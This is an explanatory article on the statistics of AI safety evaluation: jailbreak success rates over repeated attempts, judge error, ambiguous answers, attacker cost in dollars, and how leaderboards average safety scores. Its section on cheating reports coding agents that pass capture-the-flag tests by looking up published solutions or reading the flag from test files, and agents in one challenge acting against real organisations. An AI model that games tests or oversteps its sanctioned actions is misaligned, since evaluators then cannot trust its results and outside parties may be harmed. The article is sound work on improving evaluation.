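Evaluators can calculate several of these rates from the same runs. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, uses four runs of each task. If an attack compromised *k* of the four, the chance that a random selection of *n* runs includes at least one of them is

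1 − C(4 − *k*, *n*) / C(4, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A task with one compromised run counts as 0.25 at one attempt, 0.5 at two and 1 at four.

This only works if the testers finish all the runs. Suppose they stop working on each request after its first success or after 100 attempts, then divide total successes by total attempts. They still get about 2% for A. For B they get about 0.05% instead of 3%, because they spend fewer than two attempts on each of the 50 weak requests and 100 on each of the rest. The stopping rule alone makes B look safer per attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting the rate per attempt, the cumulative rate and what testers do after an early success. It also warns that attempts may depend on one another. Near-copies of a failed prompt add less than new prompts, and an attacker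 who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than if the attempts were independent.

Repeating each prompt more times can't make up for testing too few prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, where the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Sending each prompt 100 times would show more precisely how the model responds to those 150 prompts, but would leave much the same uncertainty about how it responds to others.

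### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The quantities the rates estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

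A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers drew 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. For the second, they drew one response. If each response to a request has just a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The 89% figure is therefore compatible with a very low success rate per response, as low as about one in 440 if each successful request had only one harmful response. The first method may still be better, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

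Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the effect came from repetition. They sent 100 harmful requests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat under the same kind of settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and drew 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed around 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. More randomness lowered the success probability for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others, which made the model less like B and more like A.

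Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the baseline from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods. That study gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but gave the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, its baseline was 31% and its best jailbreak reached 88%, though many of the others scored below 60%. When they sent each unaltered request 50 times at a highly random setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little, but the baseline clearly needs as many attempts as the jailbreaks.

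The second condition can fail because some requests are not clearly harmful. Of the ten supposedly harmful prompts in the same study's "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Other prompts in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A helpful answer to such a prompt raises the attack success rate without making the model less safe.

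### Judges that err more on one model

The judge is the other common source of invalid measurements. If it catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of other answers, a true attack success rate of *α* gives an expected measured rate of *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*), which is the earlier correction for judging errors in reverse. When *t* is larger than *f* and both are the same for every model, the measured rates keep the models in the right order on average, so a systematic reversal requires error rates that differ between models.

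Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and flags 16% of harmless answers for the first system, and catches 90% and flags 30% for the second. The first system's true rate could rise to 73% before its score matched the other's. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal this difference in errors, because it is 80% for both.

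There is good evidence that judges do treat models differently. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologises a lot could therefore get a different score from an equally safe one that doesn't. (Small changes to a judge's instructions matter too.)

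A judge's error rate varies, and evaluators can measure it. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared its judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge missed 25% of successful jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% of those of Grok 4.3, a difference too small to explain a large gap between the two models. The miss rate differed more between subjects, at 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. The human labels also contained mistakes. The first labellers marked five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, but the judge had passed all five as safe. Reviewers who reread them without seeing the earlier verdicts decided that none was a jailbreak.

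Judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would give a model that never fails a 100-attempt success rate of 63%. The same judge would raise B's rate from 5% to about 65% and A's from 87% to 95%, hiding most of the difference between them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar effect with a real model that answered 50 plain requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% and 50% under three automatic judging methods, compared with about 42% under manual inspection.

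### Cheating per pass and per run

The measured rate of cheating on cybersecurity tests depends heavily on the denominator. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a simulated system. Some agents cheat by searching the web for a published solution or looking for the flag in the test's own files. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models once on each of 23 challenges from the Cybench benchmark and checked all 506 runs for cheating. The agents had web access and no instruction against cheating. Of the 506 runs, 210 passed, and 78 of those involved cheating.

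| What is counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with cheating (78) | All passes (210) | 37.1% |
| Passes with cheating (78) | All runs (506) | 15.4% |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat (167) | All runs (506) | 33.0% |
| Passes with cheating (78) | Runs with any attempt to cheat (167) | 46.7% |

All four rates are correct. Readers can use the 37.1% figure to judge how far to trust a pass, and the 33.0% figure to see how often these agents tried to cheat.

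The choice of denominator also affects comparisons with earlier audits. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) that at least 0.3% of their Cybench logs contained a successful solution due to cheating. A 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues compare their 37.1% with both figures, but only the 3.4% is also a share of successful runs. The 37.1% is about 11 times as high as the 3.4%. The figure comparable to the 0.3% is 15.4%, which is about 50 times as high. Dividing 37.1% by 0.3% would give a misleading factor of more than 120.

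Some of the remaining gap comes from what each team counted. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a passing run as cheating if the agent searched for the challenge by name, even if they could not confirm that it had found a solution. The pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only passes with no sign of cheating, and the researchers attribute the whole difference to cheating. The agents could probably solve more than 26.1% of the challenges honestly, because clean passes rose when the researchers told them not to cheat, to 36.0% with a mild instruction and 34.4% with a severe one.

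Changing the denominator can also reverse a comparison of two models. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 5 of its 7, so Qwen looks worse per pass (71% against 58%). Each model had 23 runs, so Opus looks worse per run (48% against 22%). The order reverses because the rate per run equals the rate per pass multiplied by the pass rate, and Opus passed far more often. Kouremetis and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of four challenges or fewer. Opus had six more cheated passes than Qwen, which is above that threshold, but Qwen's higher rate per pass could easily be chance because Qwen had only seven passes.

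The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides by all runs, as Gray Swan does in its tracker. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), an automated monitor checks each run for any attempt to cheat. The resulting rates are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). In Kouremetis and colleagues' runs without an instruction against cheating, GPT-5.4's rate was 56.5%. Rates from different tasks and rules aren't comparable just because they share a denominator.

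A rate per run treats a run with one prohibited action the same as a run with twenty. In a separate incident, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or 8%. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts have no denominator, so a reader can't tell which model was more prone to this behaviour without knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had.

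### Answers that are neither safe nor unsafe

Some answers fit neither category. A small model may reply to a harmful request with gibberish, which a judge may reasonably label "ambiguous". HELM Safety's scoring gives such an answer half a point. An evaluator could instead give it no credit, give it full credit or leave it out. Which model looks safer in this invented example depends on that choice.

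| | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, ambiguous and harmful answers | 60%, 10%, 30% | 30%, 60%, 10% | |
| Score if ambiguous counts as 0 | 60% | 30% | A |
| Score if ambiguous counts as 0.5 | 65% | 60% | A |
| Score if ambiguous counts as 1 | 70% | 90% | B |
| Score if the evaluator drops ambiguous answers | 67% | 75% | B |

The order changes when an ambiguous answer is worth 0.6 points, the difference in safe answers (30 points) divided by the difference in ambiguous ones (50 points). None of these treatments can reverse the order if one model has at least as many safe answers as the other and no more harmful ones. Evaluators can easily check this before debating whether an ambiguous answer should earn half a point.

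In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) scored ambiguous answers from small models (up to 4 billion parameters) in six ways, counting them as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, or removing them. On HarmBench, where they compared 16 models, the main judge labelled 55% of answers ambiguous, and the gap between a model's best and worst rank across the six methods averaged 7.4 places. With a second judge, the average gap was 4.5 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, only 6% of answers were ambiguous and the average gap was 0.75 places. Ambiguous labels were much rarer for larger models on AIR-Bench, so these results shouldn't be applied to leaderboards of frontier models.

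How to score an ambiguous answer depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. HarmBench labels an answer ambiguous when the model neither complies nor explicitly refuses. Full credit seems right for measuring how much harm the model does now, since gibberish doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But the answer provides almost no evidence about whether the model would refuse once it became more capable, so an evaluator studying that should report it separately. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common for less fluent answers and for models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), so a ranking that depends on these labels partly measures general ability.

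Shaik and colleagues sensibly recommend always reporting the share of ambiguous answers, and they also propose multiplying the average score by the share of answers that are not ambiguous. A model with 40% safe and 60% ambiguous answers has an average score of 0.70 and an adjusted score of 0.28. A model with 40% safe and 60% harmful answers scores 0.40 on both, so it ranks higher on the adjusted score despite giving more harmful answers and no more safe ones. The adjusted score is therefore a poor basis for ranking models. Shaik and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic and don't claim that it measures how safe a model is.

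Leaving out unusable answers can have an even larger effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks that test knowledge and skill. In one task, models identify the root cause of a software vulnerability, and the scoring program ignores any answer it can't read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 0.2%. Neither score is a good measure of Gemma-4's ability. With standardized prompts and a better method of reading the answers, it scored 70.9%.

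The same problem affects averages of such scores across benchmarks. Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on another benchmark, SecEval, with every question in the denominator. Averaging that score with 100% gives about 55%, while averaging it with 0.2% gives about 5%. Both calculations use the same answers, but the first divides by the two readable answers on one test and by every question on the other. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompts, settings and scoring, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The models produced new answers for that comparison, so the denominator alone did not cause the changes in rank.

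Safety tests can also exclude cases for a good reason. *V³AST-Bench* counts only the tasks a model can complete in a harmless version, so an agent gets no credit for being too weak to do damage. But the tasks counted may then differ between models. Suppose agent A can complete 100 tasks and an attack compromises it on 20, while agent B can complete 40 of the same tasks and an attack compromises it on 12. A has the lower compromise rate on the tasks it can do (20% against 30%), but B has the lower rate over all 100 (12% against 20%). Comparing them on the 40 tasks both can do would show which agent resists attacks better. The rate over all 100 better reflects the damage each could do today.

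METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to make a similar choice about cheating when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were removed, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The Decoder compares this with an earlier METR estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore either less capable than Mythos Preview or far more capable, depending on how METR treats the cheating. Removing the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

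### Attacker cost in dollars

If testers can jailbreak every system given enough time, the success rate no longer separates the systems, but the effort required still can. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers succeeded against every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Measuring effort also means testers don't have to fix the number of attempts in advance. Model A from the opening example fails on half of the requests after about 35 attempts, while model B never reaches half.

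FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in money, ranking models by what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost is roughly the price of an attempt, multiplied by the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker tries before finding one that works and by the number of attempts spent on each candidate. The calculation also adjusts for similar jailbreaks, so that ten versions of the same idea don't count as ten separate weaknesses.

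The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests them. FAR.AI's main estimate assumes an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, drops those that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. An alternative estimate assumes an attacker who gives every candidate the full test.

| Model and subject | With a quick first test | Full test for every candidate |
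|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 | $719 |
| Grok 4.5, cyber | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 | $3,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | $581 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both subjects | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini in both columns, and FAR.AI found the same overall order of models at every setting it tried. The labels are less stable. FAR.AI calls safeguards "moderate" if jailbreaking costs between $500 and $5,000 and "strong" above that, so Gemini's cyber safeguards go from moderate to strong if the attacker is less efficient. Comparing Gemini's $307 with Grok's $719 would reverse their order because the two figures come from different columns. This is the same mistake as comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-attempt rate.

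The dollar cost of a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a success rate, because readers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. It also reflects how hard the jailbreak is to find, which a success rate for a known jailbreak leaves out. But if a developer halved its prices, the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model would halve too, even if the model's answers stayed the same. Dollar cost is therefore reasonable for estimating an attacker's budget but unhelpful for comparing safeguards, for which the number of attempts would be a better unit.

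The measure also has a ceiling. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for cases where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, based on the same reasoning as the limit of 3/*n* after zero failures. It can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol or, in biology, any of the four models from one another. Judging errors might contribute to the biology result. If the judge missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. But the misses probably aren't random, because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives even though its judge missed 27% of successes there.

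The definition of success also leaves out some serious risks. A jailbreak that works on half the requests in a subject isn't universal, but it would be enough for many attackers who want a particular answer. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor and says the dollar figures reflect its own tools, not a market price. The figures also differ between its publications. The announcement gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity and calls this the model's weakest subject, while the technical report gives $206, which is higher than the model's figure for chemical requests. The technical report also describes a simpler measure, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which may explain the difference.

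## Averaging scores from different tests

Leaderboards often give every test equal weight when averaging scores, but how much a point on each test counts toward the average also depends on how evaluators rescale the scores first.

### Six models on five safety tests

Release 1.16.0 of HELM Safety, dated 2 October 2025, is a convenient example because it is small enough to recompute in full. The Future of Life Institute reproduced its scores for six models. The developers have all released newer models since, so the results below show the effects of the scoring rules, not which model to use today.

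*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, describes the five tests. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, and Anthropic Red Team of conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. BBQ has multiple-choice questions that invite social stereotypes. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so it also penalizes needless refusals.

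| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
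| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.144 |

The published scores have only two decimals, so each could be off by up to 0.005 and the gap between two means by up to 0.01. That is enough to reverse the order of Gemini and Llama, whose means are 0.008 apart, but not the order of any other neighbouring pair.

HarmBench accounts for most of the spread in mean scores. GPT-5's mean is 14.4 percentage points above Grok-4's, and 11.6 of those points come from HarmBench. Ranking the models on HarmBench alone gives the same order as the mean, except that Gemini and Llama swap places.

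HarmBench's influence on the average is reasonable if a point on each test represents the same amount of harm, because the test on which models differ most should then matter most. But its influence also reflects how hard its prompts are. Kaiyom and colleagues call it the most difficult of the five tests, and they acknowledge that high scores among the top models suggest saturation.

### Rescaling changes the weights

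Evaluators who don't want one test to dominate usually rescale the scores before averaging them. Min–max scaling sets the lowest score on each test to 0 and the highest to 1:

min–max score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A z-score counts how many standard deviations a model is above or below the group's mean on that test:

z-score = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

Both formulas subtract a constant and divide by a number that differs between tests. As with chance correction, only the division can affect which model has the higher average. Averaging the rescaled scores gives the same ranking as a weighted average of the original scores, with each test's weight inversely proportional to its range or standard deviation.

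| Test | Weight in the plain mean | Weight after min–max scaling | Weight with z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| BBQ | 20% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 20% | 30.9% | 28.3% |
| XSTest | 20% | 30.9% | 34.1% |

An evaluator who averages z-scores therefore gives HarmBench about 2% of the weight and XSTest about 34%. One point on XSTest counts as much as 17.5 points on HarmBench, a weighting few people would choose deliberately.

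The next table adds two other rules. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. The same gain counts for more on a test where the model scores low, so the tests have no fixed weights. For Grok-4, a small gain on HarmBench, where it scores 0.40, raises the geometric mean about 2.4 times as much as the same gain on XSTest, where it scores 0.97. The worst-test score uses only each model's lowest score.

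| Model | Mean | Geometric mean | Min–max mean | Mean z-score | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.783 | 0.739 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.729 | 0.581 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.711 | 0.577 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.465 | −0.172 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.307 | −0.626 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.133 | −1.099 | 0.40 |

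All five rules put GPT-5 first, Claude second, DeepSeek fifth and Grok last. Only the worst-test score changes the order, by moving Llama ahead of Gemini. The gaps between models change much more than the order does. Claude leads Gemini by 5.6 points in the plain mean, but their z-scores are almost equal (0.581 and 0.577) because Claude's 27-point lead on HarmBench has little effect after normalization.

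That gap is too small to mean anything. If Claude's XSTest score had been 0.959 instead of 0.960, which rounds to the same published figure, Gemini would have been second. (These z-scores use the standard deviation of the six models. The version that divides by five instead of six would shrink every z-score by the same factor and leave the order alone.)

BBQ questions have three options, so correcting the scores for guessing would make each BBQ point count 1.5 times as much. The models would still rank in the same order by plain mean.

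### Leaving out HarmBench

Without HarmBench, the choice between raw scores and z-scores decides which model comes first.

| Model | Mean of four tests | Mean z-score | Worst of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9825 | 0.571 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9825 | 0.444 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9800 | 0.756 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9675 | −0.191 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.9650 | −0.536 | 0.95 |
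| Grok-4 | 0.9475 | −1.044 | 0.92 |

Gemini ranks third by raw mean, a quarter of a point behind GPT-5 and Claude. It ranks clearly first by z-score because it has the highest scores on Anthropic Red Team and XSTest, the two tests with the smallest spread.

A small spread in scores is a poor reason to give a test more weight, because noise can account for more of the differences between models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models from a later HELM Safety release, marks the test as saturated. If XSTest's 450 items are independent, sampling error for a model scoring 0.97 has a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points. The six models' scores have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so sampling error could account for a good part of the differences between them. On HarmBench, which had 321 prompts in the first release, the corresponding standard deviations are about 2.6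 and 21.3 points.

A sampling error of one standard deviation therefore shifts a model's z-score by up to 0.66 on XSTest but only about 0.12 on HarmBench. Z-scores give the most weight to the test that distinguishes these models least reliably. If every model had the same true score on some test, the differences between their z-scores would be pure noise but would still affect the average as much as those from any other test.

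### The other models in the table

Min–max scores and z-scores also depend on which models the evaluator includes. Removing DeepSeek R1 from the five-test table moves Gemini (mean z-score 0.549) above Claude (0.374). DeepSeek has the lowest XSTest score, so removing it narrows the spread on that test and gives Gemini's lead there more weight.

Removing Grok-4 instead has the opposite effect, putting Claude well ahead of Gemini overall, at 0.516 to 0.162. Grok's score of 0.92 accounts for most of the spread on SimpleSafetyTests, so without it, Claude's three-point lead over Gemini on that test counts more than twice as much. A developer could therefore change the order of two rivals by submitting a third model that nobody intends to use.

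Some benchmark designers acknowledge this limit. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for learning from biomedical tables, uses min–max scaling over the models it evaluates and describes the result as a comparison within the benchmark, not an absolute measure of performance. *Scientist World* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research, freezes its reference group at publication. Evaluators score later models against that group but never add them to it, because an added model would move every scale and invalidate the stored coefficients.

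Using a fixed group of models keeps old and new results comparable, but it doesn't justify the weights, which still depend on how much those models happened to differ on each test.

### Worst-test scores

Using a model's worst test score makes sense when one serious weakness is enough to cause harm, since a high score on a social bias test doesn't compensate for helping someone build a weapon. Measurement theory also gives this approach some support. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) explain in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* that the minimum, maximum and median remain meaningful when the scores share an ordinal scale.

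The condition that the scores share a scale matters because it requires 0.65 on HarmBench to be really worse than 0.93 on BBQ, even though the two tests have different prompts, scoring rules and harms. HarmBench is the lowest score for every model in the table except GPT-5, so the worst-test rule mostly ranks the models on the hardest test. Llama leads Gemini by about three of HarmBench's 321 prompts. The median is barely affected by HarmBench's low scores. It is 0.98 for GPT-5 and Claude, 0.97 for Gemini and Llama, 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Grok.

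Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a clearer reversal. Reflection AI tested open-weight models on conversations in 15 harm categories and measured how often they refused harmful requests or redirected the user. Averaged over the categories, Muse Glimmer did so 85.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 84.1%. In their worst categories, Muse Glimmer scored 71.4% (adult sexual content) and GPT-OSS-120B scored 72.3% (self-harm and suicide). Comparing these two scores assumes that failures in the two categories are equally serious, and many people would disagree.

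### When a geometric mean is right

In the 1980s, computer engineers argued about which average to use when comparing machines. They divided each program's run time by its time on a reference machine, then averaged the ratios. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned that taking the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

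*Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) reprints one of their examples, in which three computers run five programs and a lower time is better. The averages below are recomputed from the times.

| | Computer R | Computer M | Computer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 417 | 244 | 134 |
| Program 2 | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Program 3 | 66 | 153 | 135 |
| Program 4 | 39,449 | 33,527 | 66,000 |
| Program 5 | 772 | 368 | 369 |
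| Mean time relative to R | **1.00** | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Mean time relative to M | 1.32 | **1.00** | 1.08 |
| Mean time relative to Z | 1.50 | 1.09 | **1.00** |
| Geometric mean relative to R | 1.00 | 0.86 | **0.85** |
| Total time | 40,787 | **34,362** | 66,708 |

Each computer looks fastest when it is the reference, because the average of several positive ratios, multiplied by the average of their inverses, is never less than 1. M can therefore be slower than R on average when R is the reference, and faster when M is.

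With safety scores, where higher is better, the same effect makes the reference model look worse. Suppose model A scores 80% and 20% on two tests and model B scores 40% on both. Divided by B's scores, A's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Divided by A's scores, B's are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each model looks 25% better than the other when the other is the reference. The geometric mean of each model's scores is 40%, so if we use geometric means, the models tie whichever one is the reference.

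This isn't a coincidence. Fleming and Wallace proved that the geometric mean is the only average with three properties:

- Averaging identical numbers returns that number.
- The order of the tests doesn't matter.
- The average of products equals the product of the averages, so dividing every score by a reference score divides the average by the reference's average.

The proof is short for two tests. Let *F*(*a*, *b*) be the average of scores *a* and *b*. Since order doesn't matter, *F*(*a*, *b*)² = *F*(*a*, *b*) × *F*(*b*, *a*). This equals *F*(*ab*, *ab*) by the third property, which equals *ab* by the first. So *F*(*a*, *b*) is the square root of *ab*.

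Later work connected the choice of average to the scale types described earlier. Roberts's slides summarize a theorem by Aczél and Roberts (1989), *On the possible merging functions*, which builds on work by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose each test has a ratio scale with its own arbitrary unit, as weight and height do, and changing those units should change only the unit of the combined score. If the average is also continuous, does not depend on the order of the scores, and equals the common value when all scores are the same, it must be the geometric mean. If the tests instead have interval scales with a shared unit but separate zero points, a similar argument leads to the arithmetic mean.

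The result for ratio scales holds even when only the ranking matters. *Determining merged relative scores* covers continuous rules whose ranking does not change when the scores on any test are multiplied by a positive constant. Every such rule ranks results by a product of the scores raised to fixed powers, which is a weighted geometric mean apart from a final rescaling.

These theorems don't show that a safety leaderboard should use a geometric mean. A safe rate is a share of cases and has no arbitrary unit, so the argument about ratio scales applies only once an evaluator divides each test's scores by those of an arbitrarily chosen reference model. That division doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean, though.

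### The objection to geometric means

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the geometric mean. Z has the best geometric mean, but it takes almost twice as long as M to run the five programs. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argued that computers should be judged by the time they need for a given amount of work, and that the geometric mean is consistent across references but "consistently wrong". He recommended calculating the total or average time before dividing by the reference.

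Smith's example, also from Fleming and Wallace, uses two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the work. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on them, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. Y is the slowest by weighted arithmetic mean, at 38 against 28 for X and 32 for Z, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean, at 23.0 against 26.4 for X and 30.3 for Z.

Smith's argument is convincing when the evaluator knows how often users run each program. In the five-program example, program 4 takes up 97% of R's total time, so the total mostly measures that program. If users run it once for every thousand runs of the others, M's lead in total time is irrelevant. Smith therefore uses weights that reflect the actual workload.

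Expected harm is the safety-test equivalent of total time. Suppose model A fails on 1% of fraud requests and 40% of weapons requests, model B fails on 10% of each, and the two kinds of request are equally common and equally harmful.

| | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of failure rates | 20.5% | 10% | B |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 6.3% | 10% | A |
| Geometric mean of safe rates | 77.1% | 90% | B |

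Model A gives about twice as many harmful answers as model B, yet it has the lower geometric mean of failure rates. The geometric mean also changes which model looks safer when the evaluator counts safe answers instead of failures, which the arithmetic mean never does. When the frequencies and harms are known, a weighted arithmetic mean of the failure rates is the better choice because it estimates something people care about.

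A single zero also makes a geometric mean zero. On the rounded HELM Safety scores, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini each have a failure rate of zero on at least one test, so their geometric mean failure rates are all zero, however often they fail on other tests. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent, by dividing each score by the best score in its group and taking a geometric mean. It needs a special rule for groups whose best score is zero, and notes that changing the set of candidates can change the best scores it divides by.

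### Scaling between two references

Another approach fixes two references for each test, often a weak model and a strong one:

scaled score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference).

The lower reference then scores 0 and the upper one scores 1. Chance correction is a special case in which the lower reference is the score expected from guessing and the upper one is a perfect score. The distance between the references determines how much each raw point counts in the average, so a point on a test where they differ by one point counts fifty times as much as a point on a test where they differ by fifty.

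The upper reference must score higher than the lower one on every test. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which seem natural choices for the HELM Safety table, don't meet this requirement because they have the same XSTest score, so the formula would divide by zero. If the upper reference had scored lower on a test, higher scores on that test would count against a model. Only two of the 15 possible pairs avoid both problems.

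| Model | DeepSeek R1 = 0, Claude = 1 | Grok-4 = 0, Gemini = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.127 | 1.234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.000 | 1.236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.080 | 1.000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.488 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.000 | 0.396 |
| Grok-4 | −0.531 | 0.000 |

With the first pair, Gemini overtakes Claude. DeepSeek and Claude differ by 45 points on HarmBench but only one point on XSTest, so this pair gives XSTest 40% of the weight and HarmBench less than 1%. Claude overtakes GPT-5 with the second pair, but only by 0.002, which rounding could easily explain.

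Reflection AI uses two-reference scaling to combine benchmark results in the Beam report, and sensibly doesn't cut off scores below 0 or above 1. But it updates the upper reference over time, so it warns that readers can compare its averages only when they use the same set of references. AILuminate grades have the same limit. Comparing an older average with a newer one requires recalculating the older one with the new references.

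### Missing scores

Evaluators often lack a model's score on one test. If they average the available scores, they implicitly assume that the model would have matched its average from the other tests, which is generous when the missing test is hard. If Grok-4 had no HarmBench score, the mean of its other four scores would be 0.948, and it would rise from last place to third.

The Beam report gives no result for Qwen 3.8 Max on requests involving copyrighted text, one of the 15 harm categories. Across the other 14, Qwen refuses or redirects an average of 76.2% of harmful requests, which would place it sixth of 13 models, between Inkling 1T (79.1%) and Kimi K3 (74.7%). Counting the missing category as zero would lower its average to 71.1% and move it to ninth.

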